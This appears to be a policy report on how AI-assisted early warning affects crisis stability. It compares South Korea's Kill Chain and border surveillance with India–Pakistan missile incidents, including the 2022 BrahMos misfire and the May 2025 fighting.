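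In principle, a South Korean president could order a strike on the North before any wartime handover and without American consent. But much of the intelligence behind the order would come from American satellites and aircraft, and North Korea would probably hit American bases too in response. Washington would therefore have a strong claim to be consulted, which would take time.

A law that North Korea adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, all decisive powers over the country's nuclear weapons.

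### Kill Chain and the 2022 law

Kill Chain is South Korea's plan to detect preparations for a missile attack and destroy the launchers before they fire. South Korean officials described a 30-minute timetable for it in the early 2010s, with one minute to detect a launcher, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to complete the strike. It is one of three plans, alongside missile defence and, since 2016, massive retaliation against North Korea's leadership.

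South Korea's 30-minute timetable for finding and striking a missile suited the older Scuds, which take half an hour or more to fuel with liquid propellant. In 2019 North Korea began testing a new family of solid-fuel short-range missiles, which can be fired within minutes of leaving cover. Seoul can respond by working faster or by acting on earlier and weaker signs. AI can help it work faster, but even if software cut the time for detection and identification to zero, it would save only two of the 30 minutes. Most of the time is spent getting a weapon to the target, which makes it tempting to act on earlier signs instead.

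Launchers are also easy to miss. The South Korean government expected its fifth military reconnaissance satellite to enter service in June 2026, after which the five would observe the North every two hours, according to the Asia Business Daily, a Seoul newspaper. At that rate, they would have a one-in-six chance of catching a launcher that stays in the open for 20 minutes at a random time. A crew that knows the satellites' timetable can choose a time that lowers those odds. South Korea still depends on American aircraft and satellites for continuous surveillance.

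North Korea's nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. Another article allows the use of nuclear weapons when North Korea judges that a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leaders is close. Nobody outside the country knows how the automatic strike would work. It could rely on standing orders to missile units or on officers with delegated authority, and the law doesn't require a computer to make the decision. In April 2024, state media described a drill of a nuclear command system named "Nuclear Trigger" but didn't explain how the system would work if Kim Jong Un were dead or out of contact.

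Both doctrines might deter an attack, but both rest on judging what the other side is about to do.

### How a false sign could pass through both

No one has recorded a crisis that followed the course below. It is a scenario, built from the published doctrines.

Suppose that during a tense week at the border, a satellite photographs eight missile launchers outside their tunnels. They are there for a drill, but software labels the image as launch preparation. A program that combines data from several sources then finds unusual radio traffic nearby and raises its confidence score. The traffic comes from the same drill, so it should raise the score very little, but the screen now shows two sources in agreement.

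The warning reaches the president's advisers. A strike at this point is unlikely, because a mistake would mean war and the Americans may disagree with the analysis. The advisers propose a milder response, and South Korea raises its alert level, moves its own missile units out of their bases and puts F-35 stealth fighters in the air.

North Korean officers have far fewer sensors. They hear that the F-35s have taken off and may be unable to follow them on radar. Seoul would use these aircraft against launchers and leaders, and has said openly that it plans for both. North Korean law lets Kim act when he judges an attack to be close, even if he isn't certain of it. He sends more launchers out of their tunnels, this time in earnest, and in Seoul the new images seem to confirm the first label.

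From there, the crisis could turn into war in two ways. South Korea could judge an attack so likely that striking first seemed less dangerous than waiting, and fire conventional missiles at the launchers. If one of those missiles also destroyed a command post or cut a cable, North Korean units might lose contact with Pyongyang and take that as the condition their law describes. Or Kim could fire first because he feared losing the launchers.

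People could stop this at several points. An analyst might remember that the North Korean army trains hard every winter, or notice that the radio traffic and the launchers belong to one event. American officers with other sources might reject the label. An AI program with records of years of North Korean exercises could also help by reporting how often the same pattern had ended without an attack. It would do more harm if it sent a single score, with the drill counted twice, to people who had three minutes to decide.

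North Korea may also be calmer than the scenario assumes. Its forces have watched large American and South Korean exercises for decades without launching an attack. But that record covers years when Pyongyang had fewer nuclear weapons to lose and no law of this kind, so it is only limited reassurance.

### The AI that South Korea has and plans

| System | Stage | Task | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
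| Fence sensors and cameras | In use since the mid-2010s | Raise an alarm at the border fence | Soldiers in a control room |
| Weapon recommendation | Army exercise, October 2026 | Proposes weapons for targets that drones find | Battalion commander |
| Squads of soldiers and machines | Tests since July 2026, battalion trials planned for 2028 | Scouting and attack | Unit commanders |
| Robots and drones inside the DMZ | Under study | Search and reconnaissance | Not settled |
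| Research hubs for command systems and target recognition | Announced | Not yet specified in detail | Not settled |

One reason for all this is a shortage of soldiers. The armed forces shrank from about 620,000 people in 2017 to about 450,000 in July 2025, while the border stayed the same length, according to Kim Byung-kyu's column *A Warning from 10 Metres South of the MDL* (2026). Kim served for 31 years and now runs a defence research centre at Sungkyunkwan University.

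The clearest public view of decision support came from the Army TIGER+ exercise on 14 October 2026. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes how 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types sent video to a command post. After one drone found a simulated enemy position, an AI system recommended weapons and officers reviewed the recommendation. The battalion commander then gave the order, and a 120-millimetre mortar fired.

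This was an approval system, but the targets were planted and everyone expected an attack. The exercise showed that the links between drone, software and mortar work, but it did not show whether a commander would catch a bad recommendation. The army also wants each person to supervise several drones instead of one, which would leave less attention for each drone's picture.

Command systems are at an earlier stage. On 12 October the defence ministry opened the first of five AI research hubs; this one is for robots that clear mines and handle explosives. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that a hub in central Seoul will use classified data for command and control, and that another will work on automated target recognition for the air force. Kill Chain depends most on target recognition, which is also the step that went wrong in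 the scenario above. The plans for these two hubs are not evidence that such software is in service.

### Soldiers, deer and wind

The border fence already has cameras and sensors that detect touching or cutting, and soldiers in control rooms watch for alarms. Wind, snow and animals also set off the alarms. Two well-documented failures show how these false alarms affect the soldiers on duty.

In February 2021 a North Korean man swam down the east coast and walked south. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff found that cameras had caught him ten times and that soldiers had missed him eight times. Alarms sounded twice, but staff attributed them to natural causes. On New Year's Day 2022 a defector climbed the fence in the same area to return north. A sensor triggered an alarm, but the team sent to check found no damage. Cameras had recorded the man five times, but soldiers checking the recording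 looked at the wrong minutes because the server's clock was four minutes off.

The equipment detected both men, and tired or busy people explained the detections away. A program that could tell a person from a deer would have been useful on both nights. How useful such a program is depends on its false-alarm rate, because real crossings are rare. North Korean soldiers crossed the demarcation line 17 times in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026), which cites the South Korean news agency Yonhap. If each kilometre of the line produced one false alarm a day, there would be about 90,500 a year, or more than 5,000 for each crossing. If AI removed 99 per cent of them, about 53 would remain for each crossing. A crew can check that many properly, but the filter would help only if it kept the alarms for real crossings.

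A test of the fence system would have to count false alarms and missed intrusions separately by season and weather. Intruders are likely to choose storms, and error rates from a clear week in May would not hold in a January storm.

The military plans to further strengthen front-line surveillance and close blind spots in the DMZ, where North Korean work parties have moved close to the line, Park Su-chan (2026) reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. The army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, has proposed sending robots and drones into the zone instead of soldiers, and says General Brunson agreed, subject to thorough testing. Bahk (2026) reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* that Kim also warned a machine could stray across the line and cause an incident. If a robot crossed because its navigation failed, it would look to North Korea as if it had been sent deliberately.

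### A line that the two armies draw differently

Another difficulty here is that the two sides disagree about where the line is, so even a camera that can locate a soldier to within a metre cannot establish whether that soldier is trespassing.

Under South Korean rules, troops broadcast a warning when North Korean soldiers approach the border and fire warning shots once they cross. In October 2026 Kim Yo-jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, claimed that the South had made 2,780 broadcasts and fired 201 warning shots. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff called the figures broadly similar to their own. Hong Min, a researcher at the Korea Institute for National Unification, is worried by how the North's stated threshold has moved. Hong says Pyongyang threatened in late September to respond to direct fire or rounds that landed on its side. It later warned against a crossing of even one millimetre, and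 then described the warning shots themselves as a threat to its soldiers (Bahk, *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'*, 2026).

South Korean troops could therefore follow the same procedure in November as in August and get a different response. Software that shortens the time from detection to warning shot would bring them to that point sooner. The seconds saved are of little use here, because a work party takes far longer than that to build a fence.

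### False and doubtful signals

The record on this border includes errors of several kinds, and only the most recent involve AI.

In December 2022 five small North Korean drones crossed into South Korea, and one reached the sky over northern Seoul. The intrusion made the South Korean military quicker to react, and the next day it sent up aircraft again for what turned out to be a flock of birds.

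On 31 May 2023 North Korea launched a rocket carrying a spy satellite. It had told Japan beforehand when to expect the launch. At 6:41 a.m. Seoul's city government sent residents a phone alert telling them to prepare to evacuate, without saying why. The interior ministry had ordered an air-raid alert for islands off the west coast, and city staff misread its ambiguous notice as applying to Seoul. At 7:03, after the rocket had fallen into the Yellow Sea, the ministry announced that the city's alert had been a mistake.

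The alert was false, and it went out about 12 minutes after the launch. A missile fired at Seoul from the same site would have landed after about four minutes, so even a correct alert would have come too late. Software that sent a computed flight path straight to the city might have prevented both the false alarm and the delay, but it would also have removed the people who could catch an error in that path.

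On 21 September 2026, two mine explosions in the western DMZ injured three South Korean soldiers who were clearing a patrol route, but it was unclear what the blasts meant. The military announced its final findings 14 days later, after forensic tests and a joint inquiry with the UN Command. The mines were North Korean, and soldiers had deliberately planted them about ten metres south of the line; floodwater had not carried them there. But according to Kim Byung-kyu, they had been in the ground for at least 12 months, so they were weak evidence of what Pyongyang intended that September.

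Kim argues that surveillance should have caught the people who laid the mines. That is a fair criticism, and constant monitoring by machines might catch them. But the two weeks of investigation were a strength, because no missile was in flight and Seoul could establish what had happened before deciding.

In August 2015, a mine incident escalated into a crisis between the two Koreas. Mines maimed two South Korean soldiers, and South Korea responded with propaganda broadcasts over loudspeakers. On 20 August, South Korean radar detected a shell from the North. More than an hour later, South Korean forces fired dozens of rounds in response. North Korea denied having fired. Officials from both sides ended the crisis after negotiating for over 40 hours at the border village of Panmunjom.

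Part of that pattern recurred in autumn 2026, with a mine, threats about loudspeakers and then artillery. In late October Yonhap photographed what experts took for a 122-millimetre self-propelled howitzer near the shore opposite Gimpo, west of Seoul. Observers called it the first heavy weapon North Korea had placed directly on the border. The Joint Chiefs judged it an old type, not the new weapon Kim Yo-jong had threatened to deploy, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean artillery deployed along western border not seen as new weapon* (2026).

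Within days, fakes based on such press photographs were circulating. *North Korean artillery spotted from Starbucks?* (Choi, 2026) describes images in which the guns seem to stand just outside a coffee shop at a Gimpo observatory, though the observatory is 1.4 kilometres from North Korea. Some clips added soldiers with binoculars pointing south. One picture drew millions of views, according to the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress (2026). The posts began to spread on 26 October, and *Deepfakes of North Korean forces massing on border go viral* (Jeongmin Kim, 2026) exposed them the next day.

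There is no sign that the fakes misled the military, which had its own view of the guns. They still pose a problem for a warning system because the event behind them was real. An analyst who checked would have found that North Korea had moved artillery to that shore. The fakes made the guns look closer and more menacing than they were, and a second sensor confirming that the guns were there would not correct that impression. Language models that summarise social media for a command post could repeat it in an official report. Joon Ha Park (2026), in *AI deepfakes of North Korean troops expose South Korea's crisis response risks*, is more concerned with the public, who might see fabricated accounts of a clash before the government has worked out what happened. A president would then have to decide under pressure from voters who had seen those accounts.

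North Korea also makes doubtful claims about its weapons. In October 2026 it claimed to have demonstrated an intermediate-range missile that uses AI to change its path at low altitude (Aviation Week, *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability*). If the claim is true, defenders could no longer compute where the missile will land from its early speed and direction, and radars would detect it late. But missiles have manoeuvred without AI for decades, and outsiders cannot tell from a flight what software was on board. There is also reason to doubt state media. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea faked Nov. 4 cluster warhead test*, compared their photographs of a later test with satellite imagery and found doctored pictures from 2022. A false claim can still have an effect if South Korean planners shorten their timetable in response.

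### Dead telephones and a lapsed agreement

The obvious way to correct a misread drill is to ask the other side, but South Korea currently has no official line for doing so. North Korea stopped answering the inter-Korean hotlines in April 2023. In June 2026 President Lee Jae-myung said that all channels were cut, including emergency lines, and on 22 October a defence ministry spokesperson said the same of the military hotlines, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue* (2026). The two governments were relying instead on public statements, which are slow, and a leader finds it harder to withdraw a threat made in public than one made by telephone.

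On 23 October, Seoul renewed its offer of military talks with North Korea on where the demarcation line runs, as Joon Ha Park (2026) reports in *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for inter-Korean communication channels to reopen, and his spokesperson said that contact between the two militaries could help prevent accidents and miscalculation, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026).

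The UN Command has a telephone line to North Korean officers at Panmunjom, known as the pink phone, which has kept working through earlier breaks in communication. In October 2024, when the inter-Korean lines were already down, North Korea said that, to prevent a misjudgment, it had notified American forces that it was about to block roads and railways at the border. Pyongyang evidently sees some use in warning its enemies about harmless activity. But a message sent over the UN Command's line reaches the South Korean president through an American general, and it would have to arrive within Kill Chain's three minutes to affect a decision in Seoul.

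The military agreement of 19 September 2018 was meant to make such calls less necessary. It set up buffer zones on land and at sea, removed some guard posts and banned flights near the border. The no-fly strip was 10 to 40 kilometres wide on each side, according to the Asia Business Daily's *If the September 19 Inter-Korean Military Agreement is Abandoned*. In November 2023, North Korea launched a spy satellite, Seoul suspended the flight ban to resume aerial surveillance, and Pyongyang abandoned the whole agreement. South Korea suspended the rest in 2024.

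In February 2026 Lee's government announced that it would restore the no-fly zone on its own, but it failed to win the cooperation of US Forces Korea (*Chung Dong-young on USFK's lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone*, 2026). The Asia Business Daily later reported that work on the plan had stopped in March, though officials said they were still discussing it.

The no-fly zone both helps and hinders early warning. Aircraft and drones near the line help Seoul tell whether launchers are on a drill, and satellites that pass every two hours cannot fully replace them. But they also give North Korean crews more unidentified objects to misjudge, and Kill Chain would use information from the flights to choose targets. If AI can extract more information from sensors that stay well south of the border, Seoul loses a little less by keeping its aircraft away.

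## How does AI change warning between India and Pakistan?

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and deliberately fired more in May 2025. Each time, Pakistani officers had at most a few minutes to work out what was coming.

In 2005 the defence analyst Rahul Bedi told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceWar, that missiles take three to four minutes to fly between India and Pakistan. The lowest-energy formula used for the Korean flight times gives the same result for targets 160 to 280 kilometres from the launcher. Most of the largest cities are further away, so missiles would take longer to reach them.

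| Launch area and target | Distance | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Line of Control in Kashmir to Islamabad | 100 km | 2 min 20 s |
| Lahore to Delhi | 430 km | 4 min 55 s |
| Rawalpindi to Delhi | 680 km | 6 min 10 s |
| Karachi to Mumbai | 880 km | 7 min |

A low-flying cruise missile can leave even less time, because the curve of the Earth hides it from radar. A radar on a 20-metre mast cannot detect a missile 15 metres above flat ground until it is about 34 kilometres away. The speed of the BrahMos, a cruise missile that India makes with Russia, is often given as 3,200 kilometres an hour, and at that speed it would cover the distance in about 39 seconds. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos heading for an air base near the capital carried a nuclear warhead. He had reason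 to stress the danger, but his figure is consistent with this calculation.

Even with more time, a radar could not have shown whether the missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Radio waves reflect off a missile's outer skin, and software can use the echo to work out the missile's position, speed and perhaps type. The waves do not reach the warhead inside. If a nuclear and a conventional warhead have the same size and weight, the missile looks and flies the same with either.

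### Two doctrines, two chains of command

In the nuclear doctrine it published in 2003, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and threatens massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or its forces. Only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise a launch. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports that India, which keeps its warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, also requires several layers of permission before anyone may move a nuclear missile. Because India promises to wait until it has been attacked, a single false alarm is less dangerous. But the doctrine allows a nuclear response to chemical or biological attack, and in 2019 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that the future of the no-first-use policy would depend on circumstances.

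Pakistan has not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons first, because it wants them to deter India's larger conventional forces as well as its nuclear weapons. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran Pakistan's nuclear planning, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use them if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Pakistani officers who detect conventional missiles falling on air bases therefore have to judge whether India is carrying out a limited raid or starting to destroy the air force.

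The prime minister chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the army has great influence over it. That influence has grown. *Pakistan Army*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes a constitutional amendment of November 2025 that made the army chief the head of all the armed forces and created a new commander for strategic forces, who also comes from the army.

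### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

At 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, the Pakistan Air Force's operations centre detected a fast object over India, near the town of Sirsa. The military's spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, told reporters the next day that it had suddenly turned towards Pakistan and come down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50, according to Dawn (2022). It damaged property but killed nobody. The missile had flown at 40,000 feet, among airliners on two active routes, and covered 124 kilometres of Pakistani territory in three minutes and 44 seconds, an average of about 2,000 kilometres an hour. At its quoted top speed, it would have covered the same distance in about two minutes and 20 seconds.

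Iftikhar said the object was probably a missile and certainly unarmed. He declined to guess at India's motive and said that India had to explain. On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry called the incident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). On 15 March Rajnath Singh told Parliament that the release had happened at around 7 p.m. during maintenance and inspection, and that an inquiry would establish the exact cause (Rediff, 2022). The two governments' times roughly agree, since India's clocks run half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

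Pakistan was not satisfied, and in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022) its Press Information Department asked why India had not informed Pakistan immediately, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, and whether India keeps missiles ready to launch during maintenance. The department warned that, with such short distances, a misreading could have led to countermeasures "with grave consequences". Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and demanded a joint investigation, but India kept the inquiry internal.

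Unnamed Indian officials disputed parts of this account in ThePrint's *Missile accidentally fired ‘during inspection’ at secret IAF base, Pakistan ‘didn’t track’*. They said the missile came from a secret base, not Sirsa, and followed its intended path. Pakistan's version of the route was wrong, they said, and this showed that Pakistan had been unable to track the missile. They also said India had told Pakistan about the accident long before Iftikhar spoke, but would not say when or at what level. Neither side has released radar data or a call log that would settle these points.

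It is also uncertain how close Pakistan came to retaliating. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment indicated that something was wrong. Neither government confirmed this, but the Indian government's lawyer told the Delhi High Court in March 2023 that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war" (The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

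The inquiry contradicted the first explanation. In August 2022 the Indian Air Force said three officers had not followed standard procedure, and the government dismissed them, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports. The details came out when one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, sued. According to The Economic Times, the air force told the court that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box when a launcher was due to move out for an inspection. Sharma alleged that other officers had overridden pop-up safety warnings and ignored a red notice about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force rejected Sharma's claim that he could not have prevented the launch, and denied that the most senior officer he accused had been responsible for the operation.

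Sharma's petition also argued that no rule at the time prohibited live weapons in simulated exercises, according to NDTV. The air force changed its missile-handling procedures the month after the accident (The Tribune). The case was still pending in May 2024, when the judges set a hearing for that November. If Sharma is right about the pop-ups, the software gave a correct warning and people dismissed it, perhaps because they were used to seeing such warnings in drills.

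### A scenario: the same flight with an automated classifier

No public evidence shows that Pakistan was using a machine-learning classifier to monitor the border in 2022. A classifier would probably have correctly identified the missile as a BrahMos, with high confidence, because few other objects fly that fast at that height. But the missile's track would not have shown whether the launch was an accident or an attack. According to ThePrint's sources, the missile was a practice version, identical to an armed one except for the warhead, and it flew the path it would have taken in a war.

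If Pakistan's account of the path is correct, the program might first have labelled the flight a test, because the missile seemed to be heading for a firing range in Rajasthan. When the missile turned, the label would have changed within seconds. India issues notices to pilots before tests. A program that also checked for these would have found none, which would have counted against a harmless explanation, even though the notice was missing because nobody had planned the launch.

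The best evidence of an accident came from outside the radar data. The missile was alone, the week had been quiet and there was no important target at the end of its path. Software could weigh these clues too. Suppose that accidents nearly always involve one missile, while only one attack in 50 opens with a single missile. An officer who had thought an accident and an attack equally likely should, on seeing a lone missile, put the odds at 50 to one in favour of an accident. During the fighting of May 2025, the same officer might have started at 50 to one in favour of an attack, and a lone missile would only have brought the odds to even. The program's value would depend on whether it showed the officer this reasoning or only the words "BrahMos, inbound".

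AI would not have given leaders much time to decide. In the earlier worked example, the steps other than deciding took 320 seconds even with AI, while this missile was over Pakistan for only 224 seconds. Pakistan's restraint after the impact mattered more. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* credits Pakistan's public statement that the missile was unarmed, India's expressions of regret, and a ceasefire in Kashmir that was holding at the time.

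### A hotline and an agreement with a gap

A telephone line has linked the two armies' directors general of military operations, who run operations from headquarters, since 1971. Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005) reports that the governments agreed that year to upgrade the line and add another between their foreign secretaries. India did not use the military line to report its accidental missile launch in 2022, according to Bloomberg's sources. Air force officers were busy shutting down the missile systems to prevent another launch. India might not have been able to call within the first seven minutes, but a call within the hour would have let Pakistan know not to expect a second missile.

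The two countries also notify each other of ballistic missile tests, under an agreement signed in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window opens. It applies to surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. The launch site and planned path must be at least 40 kilometres from the border, and the impact area at least 75 kilometres. A ballistic missile on a 430-kilometre flight covers 40 kilometres in under 30 seconds, so these margins are thin. The notices go through foreign ministries and embassies, so each government has to pass them on to its radar crews, a step that failed before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995.

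The agreement to give notice of ballistic missile tests does not cover cruise missiles. A Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today in 2005 that the scope reflected reservations on both sides, and that the two countries hoped to move gradually towards broader commitments. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile that August. The omission matters for software because a program can check a ballistic launch against a list of notified windows and show a crew that it is expected, but no such list exists for cruise missiles, whose paths are harder to predict. Including cruise missiles would not have prevented the confusion of 2022, however, because that launch was an accident and India could not have given three days' notice of it. A 2007 agreement requires prompt notice of accidents, but only those involving nuclear weapons.

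### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the fighting that followed from official statements, videos, debris and satellite images, but many details remain in dispute.

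| Night | India's account | Pakistan's account | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 May | Struck nine "terrorist" sites, killing over 100 militants | 40 civilians dead, six Indian jets shot down | Strikes confirmed, up to four Indian jets lost |
| 7–8 May | Pakistani drones and missiles aimed at 15 places; India hit air-defence radars in reply | Denied attacking; Indian drones injured four soldiers | Video of Indian air-defence fire, wreckage of Indian drones in Pakistan |
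| 8–9 May | A second drone raid, another Pakistani radar destroyed | Denied attacking; shot down 48 Indian drones | Little independent record of India's reply |
| 9–10 May | Struck 11 military sites, limited damage at four of its own bases | Hit Indian air bases, partly with ballistic missiles | Damage visible at most of the Pakistani air bases India named, none clearly visible at Indian ones |

India would not say at first whether it had lost aircraft. On 31 May General Anil Chauhan, its chief of defence staff, acknowledged losses but rejected Pakistan's figure of six. During the fighting, which stopped on 10 May, India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. Both also used drones to cause damage, which neither had done to the other before.

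The drones made the base-rate problem worse. Indian press reports described many of Pakistan's drones as cheap and basic, perhaps sent to clutter radar screens and reveal air defence positions, with armed and surveillance drones hidden among them. India apparently sent target drones as decoys alongside its attack drones. A classifier trained on flight paths and radar echoes could sort these drones faster than a person. But each side tried to make harmless objects look dangerous, so records of peacetime traffic would have been poor training data.

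India's choice of targets affected warning more directly. It attacked Pakistani radars on 8 and 9 May and described this as a measured reply. Each radar lost also made the next raid harder for Pakistan to detect and a larger Indian attack easier to carry out. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau also says that the air force bypassed and jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences. An officer whose screen is dead or jammed would struggle to tell a limited strike from preparation for an all-out one, and software that fuses sensor data cannot replace the missing readings.

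The Indian and Pakistani publics did not agree on who had attacked. Pakistan denied sending drones on the night of 7 May, so Pakistanis saw India's reply the next morning as new aggression. More accurate sensors would not have helped, since Pakistan's military presumably knew what it had launched.

At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that had all landed in India's own state of Punjab. No evidence supports this. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile launches, or may have misread signs of a real, impending Indian attack. About 45 minutes later, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, little more than a kilometre from the offices that handle Pakistan's nuclear planning. That morning Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting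 of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place.

### False reports

Indian television channels falsely reported that Islamabad had fallen and Karachi had been attacked. An AI-altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. The most dangerous rumour was that India had struck a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base, and caused a radiation leak. The Indian Air Force denied it. The evidence consisted of invented radiation reports and footage of unclear origin, and at least one of the videos came from a different conflict.

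There is no sign that either command acted on these stories. But a false report of a strike on Pakistan's nuclear weapons is about the worst input a warning system could receive, because it would suggest that Pakistan had to use its arsenal or lose it. A language model summarising the news for a command post might have counted several channels repeating one rumour as separate sources. A real Indian strike on the nearby air base the same night would have made the rumour easier to believe.

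### Akashteer and the 94 per cent

Akashteer is the Indian Army's network for controlling air defence. It combines the army's radar data into one picture, shares it with gun and missile crews, and connects to a similar air force network called IACCS. *India's Multi-layered Air Defence Network* (2025), an article in the Indian defence magazine DefStrat, calls the May fighting the first combat test of the whole system.

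Officials have made large claims for Akashteer. Bhatt's report for the Press Trust of India, *Akashteer didn't roar or flash it listened calculated struck Kamikaze drones* (2025), credits the system with "100 per cent accuracy" and quotes a major who says that it intercepted every threat. The Indian government's briefing on 10 May acknowledged damage at four bases, so at least one attack got past India's defences. The Stimson Center's more modest conclusion that Indian defences largely defeated the drone raids is better supported. Even a perfect interception record would not show how often the system mistook a bird or an Indian aircraft for a threat, and India has not published that figure.

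In a government paper, Kumar, Kataria and Rane write that Akashteer is fully automated and that it sees faster and "decides faster" than anything else in the field. Press coverage often calls it AI, but automation does not require machine learning, and neither does fusing radar tracks. A fusion program predicts where each object will be at the next sweep, compares the prediction with the new reading, and merges reports that fit the same object. Engineers have written equations for this since around 1960, and they require no training examples. Akashteer may also contain trained classifiers, but its public descriptions establish only that it fuses radar tracks.

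Fusion rules and trained classifiers need different repairs. An engineer can usually find and correct a rule that merges two aircraft into one, but a classifier that fails on a new Turkish drone may need to be retrained on examples of that drone.

The Indian Army says it used AI to find Pakistani forces on the ground. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation, later said that AI had processed 26 years of historical data together with live feeds, which commanders saw on a single screen. The Tribune ran the headline *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. The system sounds more like machine learning because it draws on past examples, though putting several feeds on one screen is again fusion.

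It isn't clear what the 94 per cent measures. Suppose the software examined 1,000 objects, 20 of them missile launchers, and was right 94 per cent of the time about both launchers and everything else. It would find about 19 launchers and wrongly flag about 59 other objects, so three out of four of its launcher alerts would be false. If the figure means that 94 per cent of the flagged objects were launchers, only 6 per cent of the alerts were false, but the software could still have missed most of the launchers.

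Pakistan has said less about AI. Its air force attributed its success on 7 May to careful study of the electromagnetic environment and a better picture of the battle. Some outside observers suspect that the air force had linked ground radars, airborne radars and fighters more closely than India expected. If so, that was also data fusion, and it shows that a shared picture can help a defender without machine learning.

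### What each side has built since

On 13 August 2025 Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced an Army Rocket Force Command to operate conventional missiles that can strike deep inside India (Dawn's *New ‘rocket force’ to bolster strike capability* (2025)). Pakistan has disclosed little about its size or structure, and nuclear missiles stay with the separate Strategic Plans Division, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan’s Army Rocket Force* (2025). In *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals* (Singh, 2026), a retired Indian major general links the command to the failure of Pakistan's deterrence in 2016, 2019 and 2025. By April 2026 the command was training troops on the Fatah-II, one of the missiles used in May 2025, though *Pakistan conducts training launch of Fatah-II missile* (Mandal, 2026) notes that the military gave neither the location nor the results of the launch.

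Keeping conventional and nuclear missiles separate could make warning easier. If the Fatah series carries only conventional warheads, Indian leaders would have a reason to wait when a classifier identifies a missile in flight as a Fatah. But they would have to trust Pakistan's word about the warheads, and the classifier would have to identify the missile correctly within a few minutes. The new command also gives Pakistan more missiles to fire early in a conventional war, so Indian crews would have more tracks to sort when a nuclear missile would be easiest to miss.

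India has had a defence AI council and a project agency since 2019. After the May fighting, the army said it was also preparing its own language model, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. In *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, Ranjan (2026), an Indian civil servant, counts about 650 contracts between a defence innovation scheme and start-ups, and sees these and Akashteer as the pieces of a home-grown military AI. The number of contracts is a measure of effort, and most of them may have nothing to do with warning. Pakistan's air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020 but has published little about what it produces.

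### Steadier or less steady?

Indian officials and commentators tend to present AI as a source of strength. Kumar and colleagues treat Akashteer's performance as proof that India should rely on its own technology. On the Pakistani side, Tariq (2026), in *Secure Today, Vulnerable Tomorrow*, is more worried about AI's effect on human judgement and the risk of escalation. This divide reflects the balance of power as much as the technology, since the stronger side expects to gain more from faster targeting. Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) describes growing overconfidence across the region as a danger, and claims of 100 per cent accuracy are an example of it.

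Good defences did not by themselves end the exchange between India and Pakistan in May 2025, although a state that can stop a raid may have less need to answer it. Indian defences stopped most of the drones, but India's air operations chief said that "relentless attacks" had led its leaders to strike where it would hurt. Heavy Indian casualties might have brought an even harsher reply.

In the pessimistic case, software that learns the habits of Pakistani units from 26 years of records could help India find Pakistan's missile launchers on the move. In the model of pre-emption, this makes striking first more attractive to India and gives Pakistan a reason to disperse or fire its missiles sooner. The same records could also help India recognise routine movements, such as a column that leaves its barracks every spring, but Pakistan cannot see whether the Indian army is using them for this or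 to find launchers.

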